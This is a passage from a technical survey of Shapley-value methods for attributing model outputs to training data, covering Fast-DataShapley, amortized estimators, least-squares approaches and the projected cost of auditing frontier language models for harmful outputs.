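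Fast-DataShapley tested its explainer by removing the training examples with the highest estimated values, retraining the target model on the rest, and measuring its loss on the test image. This loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, so a higher loss suggests that the removed examples mattered more. A model that guesses evenly among ten labels has a loss of 2.3. The researchers did not compare the explainer's output with true Shapley values, which they considered too hard to compute for images.

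The table gives the losses after removing the top 10% of examples and the time each method took on one graphics processor. DataShapley is Ghorbani and Zou's truncated permutation sampling method. FreeShap, from Wang and colleagues, replaces each retraining run with a kernel regression that takes less compute.

| Method | Loss, MNIST | Loss, CIFAR-10 | Minutes, MNIST | Minutes, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
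| Leave-one-out | 0.51 | 1.06 | not given | not given |
| DataShapley | 0.50 | 1.14 | 262 | 554 |
| FreeShap | 1.06 | 2.25 | 27 | 53 |
| Fast-DataShapley | 4.01 | 4.52 | 39 | 72 |
| AFDS | 0.92 | 2.30 | 10 | 19 |
| GFDS | 1.06 | 2.15 | 6 | 7 |
| GFDS+ | 5.16 | 6.87 | 3 | 4 |

On MNIST, removing the ten images that Fast-DataShapley ranked highest left the model almost unable to recognise the test image. The loss was 4.01, which corresponds to a typical probability of less than 2% for the correct digit. Removing DataShapley's top ten gave a loss of 0.50, which corresponds to 61%.

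However, Fast-DataShapley ranked the training examples separately for each test image, while Sun and colleagues ranked them only once for each older method, by their contribution to accuracy on the whole test set. When the test image is a 7, the ten images chosen for removal using its own ranking can be all ten of the training set's 7s. A single ranking selects the same ten images for every test image, and these will usually include only a few 7s. Even a perfect estimate of each example's contribution to overall accuracy would therefore do badly on this test.

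The comparison would have been fair if the baselines had also ranked training data for each query separately, and they could have. Wang and colleagues define their attribution for a single test example as well as for a test set, and DataShapley can use the model's confidence on one query as its utility. The 2.5 to 13.1 times better performance that the Fast-DataShapley paper claims for its methods therefore reflects both the quality of the explainer and the advantage of ranking for each query.

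The success of GFDS+ shows that a method can do well on the 10% test without distinguishing between images with the same label. In these experiments the groups were the true labels, so each group contained ten images, exactly 10% of the training set. GFDS+ gives all the images in a group the same or nearly the same value, so removing its top 10% amounts to removing every image with one label. This produced the highest loss on both datasets. Deleting every training image with the query's label would presumably have done as well, without Shapley values or training, but the paper does not include this baseline.

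Sun and colleagues report that most of the top-ranked images share the query's label. They suggest that the others are abnormal examples, which the method could help to find. But there are no true Shapley values to compare with, so these images could equally well be mistakes by the explainer.

The results for removing 5% are more informative about individual examples, because five images are only half of those with a given label, so it matters which five the method picks. Plain Fast-DataShapley did best on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 its loss was 3.33, against 1.95 for GFDS+ and 1.65 for FreeShap. On MNIST its lead was small, with a loss of 1.20 and a reported spread of 0.40, against 1.01 for GFDS+ and 0.92 for FreeShap. FreeShap was still at a disadvantage because it used one ranking for all queries.

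Sun and colleagues also tried grouping the CIFAR-10 images without labels. The loss after 10% removal was about 1.9 when they grouped by raw pixels and about 6.9 when they grouped by the target model's internal features, nearly the same as the 7.0 they got from true labels. The choice of clustering algorithm made almost no difference. These results are encouraging for text, which seldom comes with clean labels, although ten kinds of image are much easier to separate than the many kinds of document in a fine-tuning set.

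### What the cheaper versions lose

Plain Fast-DataShapley took about a seventh of the time of DataShapley. FreeShap was roughly 30% faster than Fast-DataShapley, so the explainer's advantage over FreeShap must come from accuracy or from the number of queries it can answer. The grouped versions had the largest speed-ups. On CIFAR-10, GFDS+ took less than a hundredth of DataShapley's time, which is the basis for the paper's claim of a gain of two orders of magnitude.

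AFDS cut the training time by about three quarters. If both versions ran for the same number of steps, training the subset models must have taken at least that share of the original time, because AFDS changes only how long those models train. But AFDS also eliminated most of the gain in the removal test. Its loss after 10% removal was slightly below FreeShap's on MNIST and slightly above it on CIFAR-10, even though AFDS ranks the training data separately for each query.

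It is not obvious why. The printed algorithm for the grouped methods also stops training the subset models after $K$ epochs. If the experiments followed it, GFDS+ got the best scores from the same briefly trained models. Ten epochs would then be enough to find out which label matters for a query, and the difficulty would be learning 100 separate values from such rough utilities. GFDS's poor results fit this explanation. GFDS should be closer to the true Shapley values than GFDS+ because it treats the examples in a group separately, yet its loss on MNIST was 1.06, against 5.16 for GFDS+.

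This is awkward for an auditor, because the only lower-compute version that keeps its score cannot distinguish between documents in the same group. The lower-compute versions designed to distinguish them do little better than methods that don't use the query.

### A comparison with reference values

Yang and colleagues later compared Fast-DataShapley's values with Shapley values from long runs of random sampling. For a convolutional network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the rank correlation was 0.13, compared with 0.68 for truncated permutation sampling. For four other combinations of model and data, Fast-DataShapley's correlation was between 0.03 and 0.52.

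The 0.13 is not conclusive. It comes from a paper that presents a rival method and tests its own version of Fast-DataShapley, with a simple two-layer network as the explainer instead of a pretrained ResNet-50. Training ran for 100,000 steps and took more than ten hours on this task, but a network that small may be unable to process images well enough. The test also used ten times as many training examples as Sun and colleagues did. The reference values contain sampling noise too, although leaving out all values smaller than 0.001 in absolute value removed the worst of this noise.

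The result on their smallest dataset is harder to explain away. That dataset contains measurements of flowers, with only four features per flower, which a small network should have no trouble reading. It has 105 training examples, about as many as in the original experiments. The correlation was 0.52, the highest of the five, while truncated permutation sampling reached 0.81.

Yang and colleagues blame the assumption, shared by all learned predictors of Shapley values, that queries with similar features have similar values. They illustrate the problem with a model that classifies scientific papers partly by their citations. Two papers can have similar text but different citation neighbours, in which case the model relies on different training examples for each. An explainer given only the text cannot detect this difference, and Fast-DataShapley's correlation on this task was 0.03. The same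 problem could arise with a language model if two prompts look alike but the model relies on different parts of the training data for each.

The low correlations are consistent with the high losses in the removal experiments, because an explainer can rank the right ten images highest for each query just by recognising the digit. It can still get the order of those ten and the values of the other 90 wrong.

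### A nearest-neighbour vote in place of retraining

Panda and colleagues avoided training any subset models when they tested FW-Shapley, the explainer for weighted Shapley values, on data valuation. They trained one image classifier on the full dataset and used its internal features to measure the similarity between images. To find a subset's utility, they took the images in it that were most similar to the query and held a majority vote of their labels. They used this vote in place of the prediction of a model trained on the subset.

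Their explainer also differs in form from Sun and colleagues'. It takes a batch of training examples and a batch of examples to be explained, and computes the similarity between every pair, setting it to zero if the labels differ. Another network converts the similarities into values. Because the explainer takes the training examples as input, it doesn't need a separate output for each one, which makes large training sets manageable.

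Panda and colleagues tested it by looking for mislabelled training images in two datasets, one of house numbers and one of clothing. On both, it found them about as well as KNN-Shapley, an established method that uses the simple structure of nearest-neighbour classifiers to compute their Shapley values. KNN-Shapley took 456 minutes on the 26,000 test images of house numbers. The explainer took 30 minutes to train and 1.3 minutes to run, so the whole procedure was about 14 times faster.

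This is a fairer account of speed than one that leaves out the training time. But KNN-Shapley does not retrain the target model either, so the 14-fold gain comes from replacing one fast calculation with a faster one. It does not show how much time an explainer would save if each utility required a real training run. As in the experiments of Sun and colleagues, there were no true values for comparison, and quite rough estimates can succeed at finding wrong labels.

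Another weakness of using the stand-in for audits is that all the subsets share features from a classifier trained on the full dataset. If a harmful document changed how the classifier represents its inputs, that change remains when the document is left out of a subset. The document's value will then be too small, because the vote captures only what the document contributes as a neighbour of the query.

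### What stands in the way of generative models

Sun and colleagues open their paper by discussing payments to the suppliers of data for AI-generated content, but their experiments cover only classification. They think the method could be adapted to generative models, but say that retraining a large one is extremely expensive and that a reasonable utility function is hard to design.

The second obstacle seems the smaller of the two for an audit, because the probability of a given harmful output is at least a usable starting point. There is another difficulty, which Fast-DataShapley does not mention. Its explainer has a column for each of ten labels, and its training draws the labels with equal probability. A language model has too many possible replies to give each one a column, so its explainer would have to take the reply as input along with the prompt, and somebody would have to choose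 which replies to train it on.

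## Can the explainer be trained on cheap, noisy estimates instead?

Fast-DataShapley's explainer learns from the utilities of subsets, through a loss designed for Shapley values. A simpler approach is to make a very rough estimate of each training example's Shapley value, then train a network to predict these estimates by ordinary regression. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, showed that such a network can be much more accurate than the estimates it learns from. They tested it on up to 50,000 training examples, compared with 100 for Fast-DataShapley. But their network predicts how much each example adds to a model's overall accuracy, whereas an auditor needs to know how much each example added to one harmful output.

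### Why noise averages out and bias does not

To estimate an example's value, the method draws a few random subsets of the other examples. For each subset, it trains one model with the example and one without. It then averages the differences in utility across the subsets. With so few subsets, the estimate can be far from the true value, but it is unbiased, so the errors would cancel out over many repetitions.

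Suppose a training set contains 100 similar documents, each with a true value of 0.002, and the rough estimate for each is either 0 or 0.004 with equal probability. A network that cannot distinguish the documents must give them all the same value, and the value that minimises the squared error is the average of the 100 estimates. That average will typically be within about 0.0002 of the true value, even though each estimate is off by 0.002.

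Covert and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network's mean squared error against the true values and $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}$ its mean squared error against the rough estimates. $N$ is the average variance of the estimates and $B$ their average squared bias. Then

$$\Big(\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal{L}}-N}-\sqrt{B}\Big)^2\le\mathcal{L}\le\Big(\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal{L}}-N}+\sqrt{B}\Big)^2$$

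If the estimates are unbiased, both sides equal $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}-N$, so the true error is the training loss minus a constant, and lowering one lowers the other. If they are biased, a network that fits them as well as possible has a training loss of $N$ and a true error of $B$, and more estimates of the same kind will not reduce that error.

Truncated permutation sampling shows how this could mislead an auditor. In the earlier example of a harmful document and one that teaches refusal, truncation gave both a value of zero instead of 0.2 and −0.2. These estimates have no variance, so a network could reach a training loss of zero while its mean squared error against the true values was 0.04. Covert and colleagues left truncation out of their estimator, noting that it would bias both the estimates and the predictions. They did set a minimum subset size (5 examples for tabular data and 100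 for images), so their values omit what an example would add to a smaller training set. Their reference values omit this too, so the accuracies they report do not reflect the omission.

An experiment on feature attribution, where the players are patches of an image, shows that bias can matter more than the size of the error. Of the three estimators tested, SGD-Shapley often had the lowest squared error, but earlier work had found it to be biased. Networks trained on estimates from the other two did better than the estimates they were trained on, while a network trained on SGD-Shapley's estimates did worse.

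Variance slows training without changing what the network eventually learns. For a linear model, Covert and colleagues prove an upper limit on the remaining error that rises with the noise and is inversely proportional to the number of training steps. They expect neural networks to behave similarly, but acknowledge that enough noise could make the method ineffective. The theory also assumes fresh noise at every step, whereas in the experiments each example had a single fixed estimate, which a large network could memorise. The researchers limited this risk by checking the network against a separate set of estimates to decide when to stop training.

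### How accurate the predictions were

The tabular experiments used particle-physics measurements (the MiniBooNE dataset) and census records, with 250 to 10,000 training examples. 20% of the examples had wrong labels. The utility was the accuracy of a logistic regression on 100 held-out examples. Covert and colleagues computed reference values for 250 of the training examples by running the same sampling procedure with 10,000 samples per example.

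On MiniBooNE, a network trained on estimates from 50 samples per example had a correlation above 0.9 with the reference values. It kept a correlation of about 0.9 on both datasets as they grew to 10,000 examples, while the raw estimates became steadily less accurate. The raw estimates must have worsened partly because accuracy on 100 held-out examples changes in steps of 0.01, whereas the average value of 10,000 examples is at most 0.0001. Most samples therefore show no change, and the rest show a change far too large. With only 250 examples to learn from, the network improved little on the raw estimates.

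The noisy estimates need few samples per example, but the total computation is still large. Taking 50 samples for each of 10,000 examples, with two models per sample, requires fitting a million logistic regressions.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers valued all 50,000 training photographs after mislabelling 10% of them. They used the distributional Shapley value, which averages an example's contribution over random datasets from the same source instead of subsets of one fixed training set. These datasets had only 100 to 1,000 images, so the values measure contributions to training sets much smaller than 50,000. The utility was again the accuracy of a logistic regression, this time on features from a pretrained image network.

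With five samples per image, the raw estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with the reference values, compared with 0.81 for the network's predictions. Distributional values are also defined for images outside the training set, so the network could be tested on unseen images. It was nearly as accurate on these as on the images it had learned from. With a large dataset, a developer could therefore make estimates for part of the data and use the network to value the rest.

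The network was also good at finding the wrong labels. A random mislabelled image had a lower predicted value than a random correct one about 98% of the time, compared with 78% for raw estimates from five samples and 94% for raw estimates from 100. This doesn't mean that its values were more accurate than the 100-sample estimates. If five independent samples give a correlation of 0.58, then 100 should give about 0.95, well above the network's 0.81. The network sees the photographs themselves and can probably learn to recognise a wrong label directly. (Covert and colleagues also attribute part of the result to its training on raw images.)

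### Ordinary regression or a Shapley loss

Covert and colleagues compared their method with FastSHAP, the explainer that Jethani and colleagues trained with the least-squares loss, but only on feature attribution. Both methods used the same type of network to explain photographs divided into 196 patches. With equal total compute, including that used for the rough estimates, their errors were about the same, though FastSHAP was slightly more accurate at the largest budget. Both were far more accurate than running KernelSHAP separately on each photograph.

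The main advantage of ordinary regression is that it works with any unbiased estimator, so it can benefit from better ones. Witter and colleagues offer a candidate that fits a simple model to the utilities of some subsets, computes that model's Shapley values exactly, and corrects them using subsets the model has not seen. Keeping the two groups of subsets separate makes the result unbiased, and its variance is low if the simple model fits well.

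Squared error works poorly as a training loss when values differ greatly in scale. Covert and colleagues found this with the Banzhaf value, which resembles the Shapley value but weights all subsets equally. A few photographs had much larger values than the rest and dominated the loss. The network had lower squared error than the raw estimates but ranked the patches within each photograph less accurately. Shapley values varied less in scale, partly because the efficiency constraint fixes their total. The totals for harmful outputs would be less similar. A short reply might have a probability of 0.4 and a long one $10^{-30}$, and a network trained on both would in effect ignore the long one. The logarithm of the probability would probably be a better utility.

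An amortised explainer can also be accurate on average but inaccurate on individual inputs. *Selective Explanations* (2024) partly addresses this for feature attribution by identifying inputs where the explainer is likely to do poorly and combining its answers there with Monte Carlo estimates.

### Li and Yu's least-squares estimators

Li and Yu (2024), in *Faster Approximation of Probabilistic and Distributional Values via Least Squares*, use the least-squares problem to derive an estimator that never has to solve a regression. For Shapley values it works as follows:

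1. Draw a subset size $k$ with probability proportional to $1/(k(n-k))$, then a random subset of that size.
2. Train a model on the subset and measure its utility.
3. After many draws, average for each document the utilities of all the subsets that contained it.
4. Multiply these averages by $H_{n-1}$, then shift them all by the same amount so that they add up to $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$.

In the example with near-duplicates A and B and an irrelevant document C, all six subsets are equally likely and $H_2$ is 1.5:

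| Document | Average utility of subsets containing it | Multiplied by 1.5 | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.410 | 0.615 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.410 | 0.615 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.277 | 0.415 | 0 |

Each trained model improves the estimates of every document in its subset, which is half of all documents on average. For an error of $\epsilon$ and a failure probability of $\delta$, Li and Yu prove that the number of models needs to grow only as

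$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}(\log n)^2\log\frac{n}{\delta}$$

compared with $\frac{n^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{n}{\delta}$ for permutation sampling. The advantage appears only with large datasets. With a thousand examples, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the constants in their proof give about 1.2 billion models, against the 2.1 billion calculated earlier for permutation sampling. With 100,000 examples the figures are about 420 billion and 30 trillion. The subset scheme of Jia and colleagues has a growth rate at least as good for Shapley values. Li and Yu's approach covers many weighted values as well, and for some of these the factor $(\log n)^2$ disappears.

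Li and Yu also devised a trainable version, TrELS, in which a network takes a training example and returns its value. Training reduces the squared difference between each subset's utility and the sum of the network's values for its members. Training has no efficiency constraint, so all the values are off by a common amount. To find that amount, Li and Yu add an imaginary document that affects no model. Its true value is zero, so the value it receives in training is the common error, which they subtract from the other values before rescaling them.

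TrELS was tested on 10,000 images of clothing and 10,000 of handwritten digits, using a distributional value that favours small datasets. Training took 10 million utility evaluations, or 1,000 per example. The network ranked unseen clothing images more accurately than Monte Carlo estimates that used 20,000 evaluations per image. At that rate, 10 million evaluations would have covered only 500 images. But the networks with the best rankings predicted the size of the values poorly, which would be a problem for an auditor who wants to add up the values to measure a source's total responsibility.

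Covert and colleagues point out that this method needs more memory as the dataset grows. The loss for a single subset contains the network's output for every example in it, so training must handle all of them together. Li and Yu kept their subsets to at most 1,000 examples. Regression on rough estimates can instead process one example at a time.

### From one score per example to one per pair

Both networks give each training example a single value for its contribution to accuracy on a whole test set. *MATES* (2024) similarly trains a model to predict the influence of a language model's pretraining data, using the measured effect of a single training step as the target, and selects data based on the predictions. An auditor could instead define the utility by one harmful output, but would then need new estimates and a new network for every query. To avoid this, the network must take both a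 training example and a query, and return a score for the pair.

Covert and colleagues propose a way to train such a network in an appendix on datamodels. A datamodel is a linear regression that predicts a model's output on one query from the list of examples it was trained on, and the regression's coefficients serve as attribution scores. Suppose each example enters the training subset independently with probability $q$. The score of example $i$ for query $x$ is then

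$$\zeta_i(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}q^{|S|}(1-q)^{n-1-|S|}\big[v_x(S\cup\{i\})-v_x(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, so sampling a few subsets gives an unbiased estimate that can serve as a training target. Trained models can be reused across queries, so two models trained on the same subset, with and without example $i$, provide a target for that example paired with every query in the explainer's training set.

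These scores are not Shapley values and can differ from them enormously. In the earlier case of forty near-duplicates, each had a Shapley value of 0.01. But with $q=1/2$, a document makes a difference only if the other 39 are all absent, so its score is $0.40/2^{39}$, less than a trillionth. An easy fix is to draw $q$ at random between 0 and 1 for each subset. The weights then average out to those of the Shapley value, as a formula in Li and Yu's paper implies.

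Covert and colleagues did not test the proposal. They speculate that the network would generalise to new queries, and note that handling two inputs would require a more complex design. Since then, it seems no one has published a test that uses Shapley values from retraining as the targets. Panda and colleagues' explainer does score pairs, but its training targets came from a nearest-neighbour vote.

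The nearest attempt outside the Shapley framework is *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025), which deals with image generators. It starts from a slow method that makes a model unlearn one generated image, then measures how much worse the model gets at reproducing each training image. The researchers ran this method on 5,000 generated images, with 10,000 candidate training images for each, and trained a network to predict how it ranked the candidates. The network converts each image and its caption into a list of numbers, and a pair's score is the similarity between their lists.

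For a generator trained on 100,000 images, this cut the time per query from 2.28 hours to 18.7 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues then removed the 4,000 highest-ranked images for each query and retrained the generator. Its loss on the query rose by 0.0094, compared with 0.0107 when the slow method ranked the images, 0.0080 when the same image and text features ranked them before training, and 0.0035 when images were removed at random. Training therefore closed about half of the gap between the original features and the slow method.

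They also found that, with a fixed number of ranks to compute, covering more queries with fewer training images each worked better. This is encouraging for the datamodels proposal, which also depends on spreading a limited budget over many pairs. But ordinary squared-error regression on the ranks failed to converge, so they had to use a different loss. Ranks also don't measure how large an influence is or how widely it is spread. The network reproduces the slow method's mistakes too, as expected from the bound on bias. *Influcoder* (2026) applies the same kind of training to language models, using rankings from gradient-based influence scores as targets.

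## What would the method cost for a frontier model?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what a Shapley explainer would cost for a frontier language model. The totals below are rough calculations based on published training costs and simple assumptions. Tracing outputs to single documents would cost far more than any budget allows. Tracing them to about twenty large data sources, using small models in place of the large one, would cost roughly a tenth as much as the original training run.

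### The fewest models that can determine the values

The explainer that Sun and colleagues trained has a separate output for each training example, and these outputs enter its loss only as sums over subsets of the examples. With a language model, a developer could afford to train only a limited number of models, $M$, on such subsets, and would have to reuse them for every query.

Let $A$ be a matrix with a row for each subset and a column for each of the $n$ documents. An entry is 1 if the document belongs to the subset and 0 if it does not, so the predicted sums for a query $q$ are $A\phi(q)$. Now take any list of numbers $z$, one per document, for which

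$$Az=0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i=0$$

Adding $z$ to the predicted values changes neither the sum for any subset nor the overall total, so the loss stays the same and training cannot distinguish the two sets of values. The lists with $Az=0$ form the null space of $A$. The two conditions give $M+1$ equations in $n$ unknowns, which leaves at least $n-M-1$ independent directions in which the values can change without affecting the loss. The data can determine the values only if there are $M\ge n-1$ models.

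For example, suppose document A alone is responsible for a rise of 0.40, while B, C and D are irrelevant. A developer has trained one model on A and B and another on A and C, and both show the full rise. Each row of this table fits the evidence perfectly:

| A | B | C | D | A + B | A + C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
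| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The first row is correct. The last row attributes none of the harmful output to the document that caused it, and wrongly attributes the output to two others. Training a third model on A alone would show which row is correct.

Training on more queries doesn't help, because each query has its own values but uses the same subsets. Sharing one network across queries doesn't help either, because each document has its own weights in the last layer. Adding multiples of $z$ to those weights changes the predictions without changing the loss on any query. Plain gradient descent never moves the last layer in these directions, so it cannot correct errors there.

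If the last layer starts at zero, training on the two models above would end at 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 and −0.10. More generally, if every document contributes independently, the utilities contain no noise and the subsets are drawn at random, the explainer recovers on average a share $M/(n-1)$ of the squared variation between the documents' values. For a thousand models and a million documents, that is 0.1%.

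Pairing each subset with its complement, as Covert and Lee recommended, reduces the error from interactions between documents but raises the minimum number of models to $2(n-1)$. The predicted sums for a subset and its complement add up to the total, which the efficiency constraint already fixes, so the second model of each pair adds no new equation.

Using $n-1$ models is enough only if the documents contribute independently. Witter and colleagues note that regression then returns the exact values once the sampled subsets allow only one solution. For other utilities, they tested estimators with $10n$ to $640n$ evaluations, which for a million documents means at least ten million models.

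### Two ways round the minimum

One way is to assume that nearly all the values are zero. If only $k$ documents matter, then by the theory of compressed sensing, which is about recovering sparse signals from few measurements, the method needs only on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ random subsets. For 100 influential documents in a million, this means perhaps a few thousand models. The training loss would also need a penalty that favours solutions with few non-zero values. There is some evidence that such assumptions help when evaluations are scarce. Witter and colleagues report that ProxySPEX, which keeps only the most influential terms of a fitted model, is more accurate than KernelSHAP with $5n$ evaluations or fewer, but less accurate with more. However, sparsity is a poor assumption if the harm comes from tiny contributions by many documents in a whole class of text, such as stories about evil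 AI.

The other way is to compute each value from the document's content, as Panda and colleagues' explainer does. Suppose a document's value is a weighted sum of 1,000 features of its text. Each query then has only 1,000 weights to find, however many documents there are, and about 1,000 models could be enough. But two documents with the same features get the same value, even if only one of them taught the model the harmful answer. Random subsets of a large corpus also contain nearly the same mixture of text, so models trained on them behave alike and reveal little about which features matter.

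Free text is another reason the explainer must read its inputs in this way. Sun and colleagues' output layer has one number for each combination of training example and label. A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. With a million documents, the same layout would need 100 billion outputs to cover a single token. There are $10^{100}$ possible twenty-token replies, and training would cover only a minute fraction of them.

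If the utility is the logarithm of the reply's probability, an auditor can add up the values for the reply's tokens, because Shapley values are linear. The network then doesn't need a separate output for every reply, but it still needs 100 billion outputs for every token. A network that takes the reply as an input needs one output per document, and one that also takes the document as an input needs only one output in total.

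### The bill for single documents

The Shapley kernel gives subsets of $k$ documents the same total weight as subsets of $n-k$, so the average subset contains half the data. If the cost of training is proportional to the amount of data, then

$$\text{total cost}=\frac{M}{2}\times r\times C$$

where $C$ is the cost of training the target model once on all the data. The factor $r$ is 1 if the subset models are the same size as the target. If they are proxy models, which are smaller models trained in place of the target, $r$ is the cost of a proxy on the full data as a fraction of $C$. The formula leaves out the explainer's own training and the scoring of queries, which should be small by comparison.

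Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run with a public estimate, at about $5\times10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. In a separate analysis, it estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million, but warns that these figures depend on vague statements by xAI.

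The uncertainty is considerable. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars as follows:

$$\text{cost}=\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}\times\text{utilisation}\times 3600}\times\text{price per chip-hour}$$

The pretraining cost estimates for two Chinese developers assume that 15% to 35% of the chips' peak speed was used, at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Under the same assumptions, Grok 4 would have cost between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. The $490 million figure is lower mainly because it implies that about 57% of peak speed was used.

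Newer models probably cost more to train. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate, starting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, a frontier training run at the end of 2026 would cost nearly $3 billion.

Frontier developers rarely disclose the size of their datasets, but *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) reports training much smaller models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on an open dataset of 4 trillion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per document, that would be 4 billion documents. The table applies the cost formula to this number and to some smaller ones, at $490 million per full run. For documents, it uses the minimum of about one model per document.

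| Players | Models trained | Relative cost of each proxy, $r$ | Total in full runs | Total in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion documents | 4 billion | 1 | 2 billion | 980 quadrillion |
| 1 million documents | 1 million | 1 | 500,000 | 245 trillion |
| 1 million documents | 1 million | 1/1,000 | 500 | 245 billion |
| 20 sources | 200 | 1 | 100 | 49 billion |
| 20 sources | 200 | 1/1,000 | 0.1 | 49 million |

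For comparison, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026 at just under $10 billion. Valuing a million documents would take about six years of spending at that rate, even with proxies that cost a thousandth as much as the target.

Time is also an obstacle. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4, a model released in 2023, more than 20 times a month. At 20 runs a month, 500,000 runs would take about 2,000 years. Lee expects a site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027, which would reduce this to about 185 years.

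### Small effects and random variation

So far the calculation has assumed that training on the same subset always gives the same model. The result also depends on the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. Suppose that a million documents together raise the probability of a harmful output by 0.40, and that this probability has a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds. The average document then has a value of 0.0000004. If we trained one model with the document and one without it, using different seeds, the random difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 0.014, which is about 35,000 times the document's value.

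Regression does better because each model provides information about every document at once. With subsets drawn from the Shapley kernel, the typical error in a document's value from seed variation alone is about

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2H_{n-1}}{M}}$$

where $s$ is the variation between seeds and $2H_{n-1}$ is the constant from the explainer's error bound, about 29 for a million documents. Bringing the error down to the size of the average value would take about 18 billion models, or 18,000 times the minimum of $n-1$.

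This requirement applies to harm that is spread evenly over the dataset. Concentrated harm is much easier to detect. If forty documents had values of 0.01 each, about 720 models would bring the error from seed variation down to 0.002. There would still be far fewer models than documents, so the auditor would have to rely on sparsity, and interactions between the documents would add error. Averaging the utility over many similar harmful queries would also reduce the noise, as long as a change of seed doesn't push all of them in the same direction.

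### Twenty sources instead of a million documents

If the players are instead twenty large sources, such as websites, vendors or types of text, the minimum is nineteen models. With 200 models, the number in the table, the developer has ten evaluations per player, the lowest ratio that Witter and colleagues tested. The average source accounts for 0.02 of the 0.40 rise, and seed variation of 0.01 would cause an error of only about 0.002.

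Interactions between sources are probably a bigger problem. If two sources teach the same harmful answer, a sum of fixed values cannot fit every subset, and the misfit affects the regression much as noise does. A typical misfit of 0.1 would produce an error of about 0.019 per source with 200 subsets, nearly as large as the average value. Using 1,000 subsets would reduce the error to 0.008 but raise the total compute from a tenth of a full run to half.

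A tenth of the cost of a training run is still a lot of money, about $49 million for Grok 4 and nearly $300 million for a model that cost $3 billion. But developers already spend much more than that on experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for only about $500 million of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Audits costing a tenth as much as those runs would have added about 1% to the total.

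An explainer would save little compute here. Once the 200 proxies exist, a developer can score a new query with all of them and then solve a regression with twenty unknowns. The regression takes almost no time. If each proxy has about a thirtieth of the target's parameters, scoring the query with all 200 takes roughly as much compute as seven passes through the target model.

Developers already do something very similar when choosing what to train on. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) divided 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics, or into 288 combinations of topic and format. It trained small models on random mixtures of these domains and fitted a linear regression whose coefficients estimate how much each domain contributes to performance. For 24 domains, it used 512 models of 30 million parameters to choose the data for a target model of 1 billion. By the usual rule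 that compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, each small model used about a thousandth of the compute of a target run, and all 512 together used about half. For 288 domains, it used 1,024 models of 60 million parameters, which together took nearly four times the compute of a target run.

Their results also show how much the choice of subsets matters. Earlier methods usually sample mixtures close to the dataset's natural proportions. With 288 domains and 1,024 models, predictions based on such mixtures had a rank correlation of at most 0.39 with actual performance, whichever regression they tried. Baniecki and colleagues instead filled each domain to a fixed cap or left it out, with at most one domain per mixture partly filled. Half as many models trained on these mixtures gave a better fit than the full set trained on conventional ones. On one benchmark, the conventional mixtures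 produced only a fifth as much variation in performance, so the regression had little variation to fit.

*LinMix* is not an audit method, and its coefficients aren't Shapley values. Every mixture has the same number of tokens, so leaving out one domain means including more of others, whereas a Shapley subset contains less data. The targets in *LinMix* are averages over benchmarks or large test sets, which are less noisy than the probability of one harmful reply.

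An auditor who finds a source with a high Shapley value could divide it into twenty parts and repeat the procedure. This would work best if the harm is concentrated in a few places. If it is spread evenly, the effects get smaller each round until they can't be distinguished from noise.

### Do small models give the right answer for large ones?

The case in which the method is practical depends on proxy models that need only a thousandth of the target model's compute. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested how well small models can stand in for large ones by training language models of different sizes on ten datasets. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and selection algorithms produced the other four. From one training dataset to another, the losses of models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on six test sets generally rose and fell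 together, although the smaller model took 175 times less compute.

When the small model used 370 times less compute than the large one, the correlation between their results remained high on four of the six test sets but was poor on two sets of factual questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The language experiments did not include a gap as large as a thousandfold. Auditors also need results for individual queries, where the evidence is weaker. The small and large models agreed well on most individual items of HellaSwag, a common-sense test, but less well on individual SQuAD items.

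They found that the small models' losses closely tracked the large model's even on some tests where the small models did no better than random guessing. A proxy's log-probability for a harmful reply might therefore be informative in an audit even if the proxy would practically never give that reply. However, they found this agreement on ordinary benchmarks, and it might not hold for harmful behaviour that depends on abilities found only in large models.

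Khaddaj and colleagues also tested attribution itself, but only for image classifiers. They used a gradient-based method to compute scores from small proxy models, then used those scores to predict the largest model's results after retraining on random subsets of the data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results, called the linear datamodelling score, fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 on ImageNet photographs when the proxies were 1,000 times smaller. Using a small model therefore lost little accuracy, but 0.21 is already a low score, which they attribute partly to the limits of current methods and partly to random variation in training.

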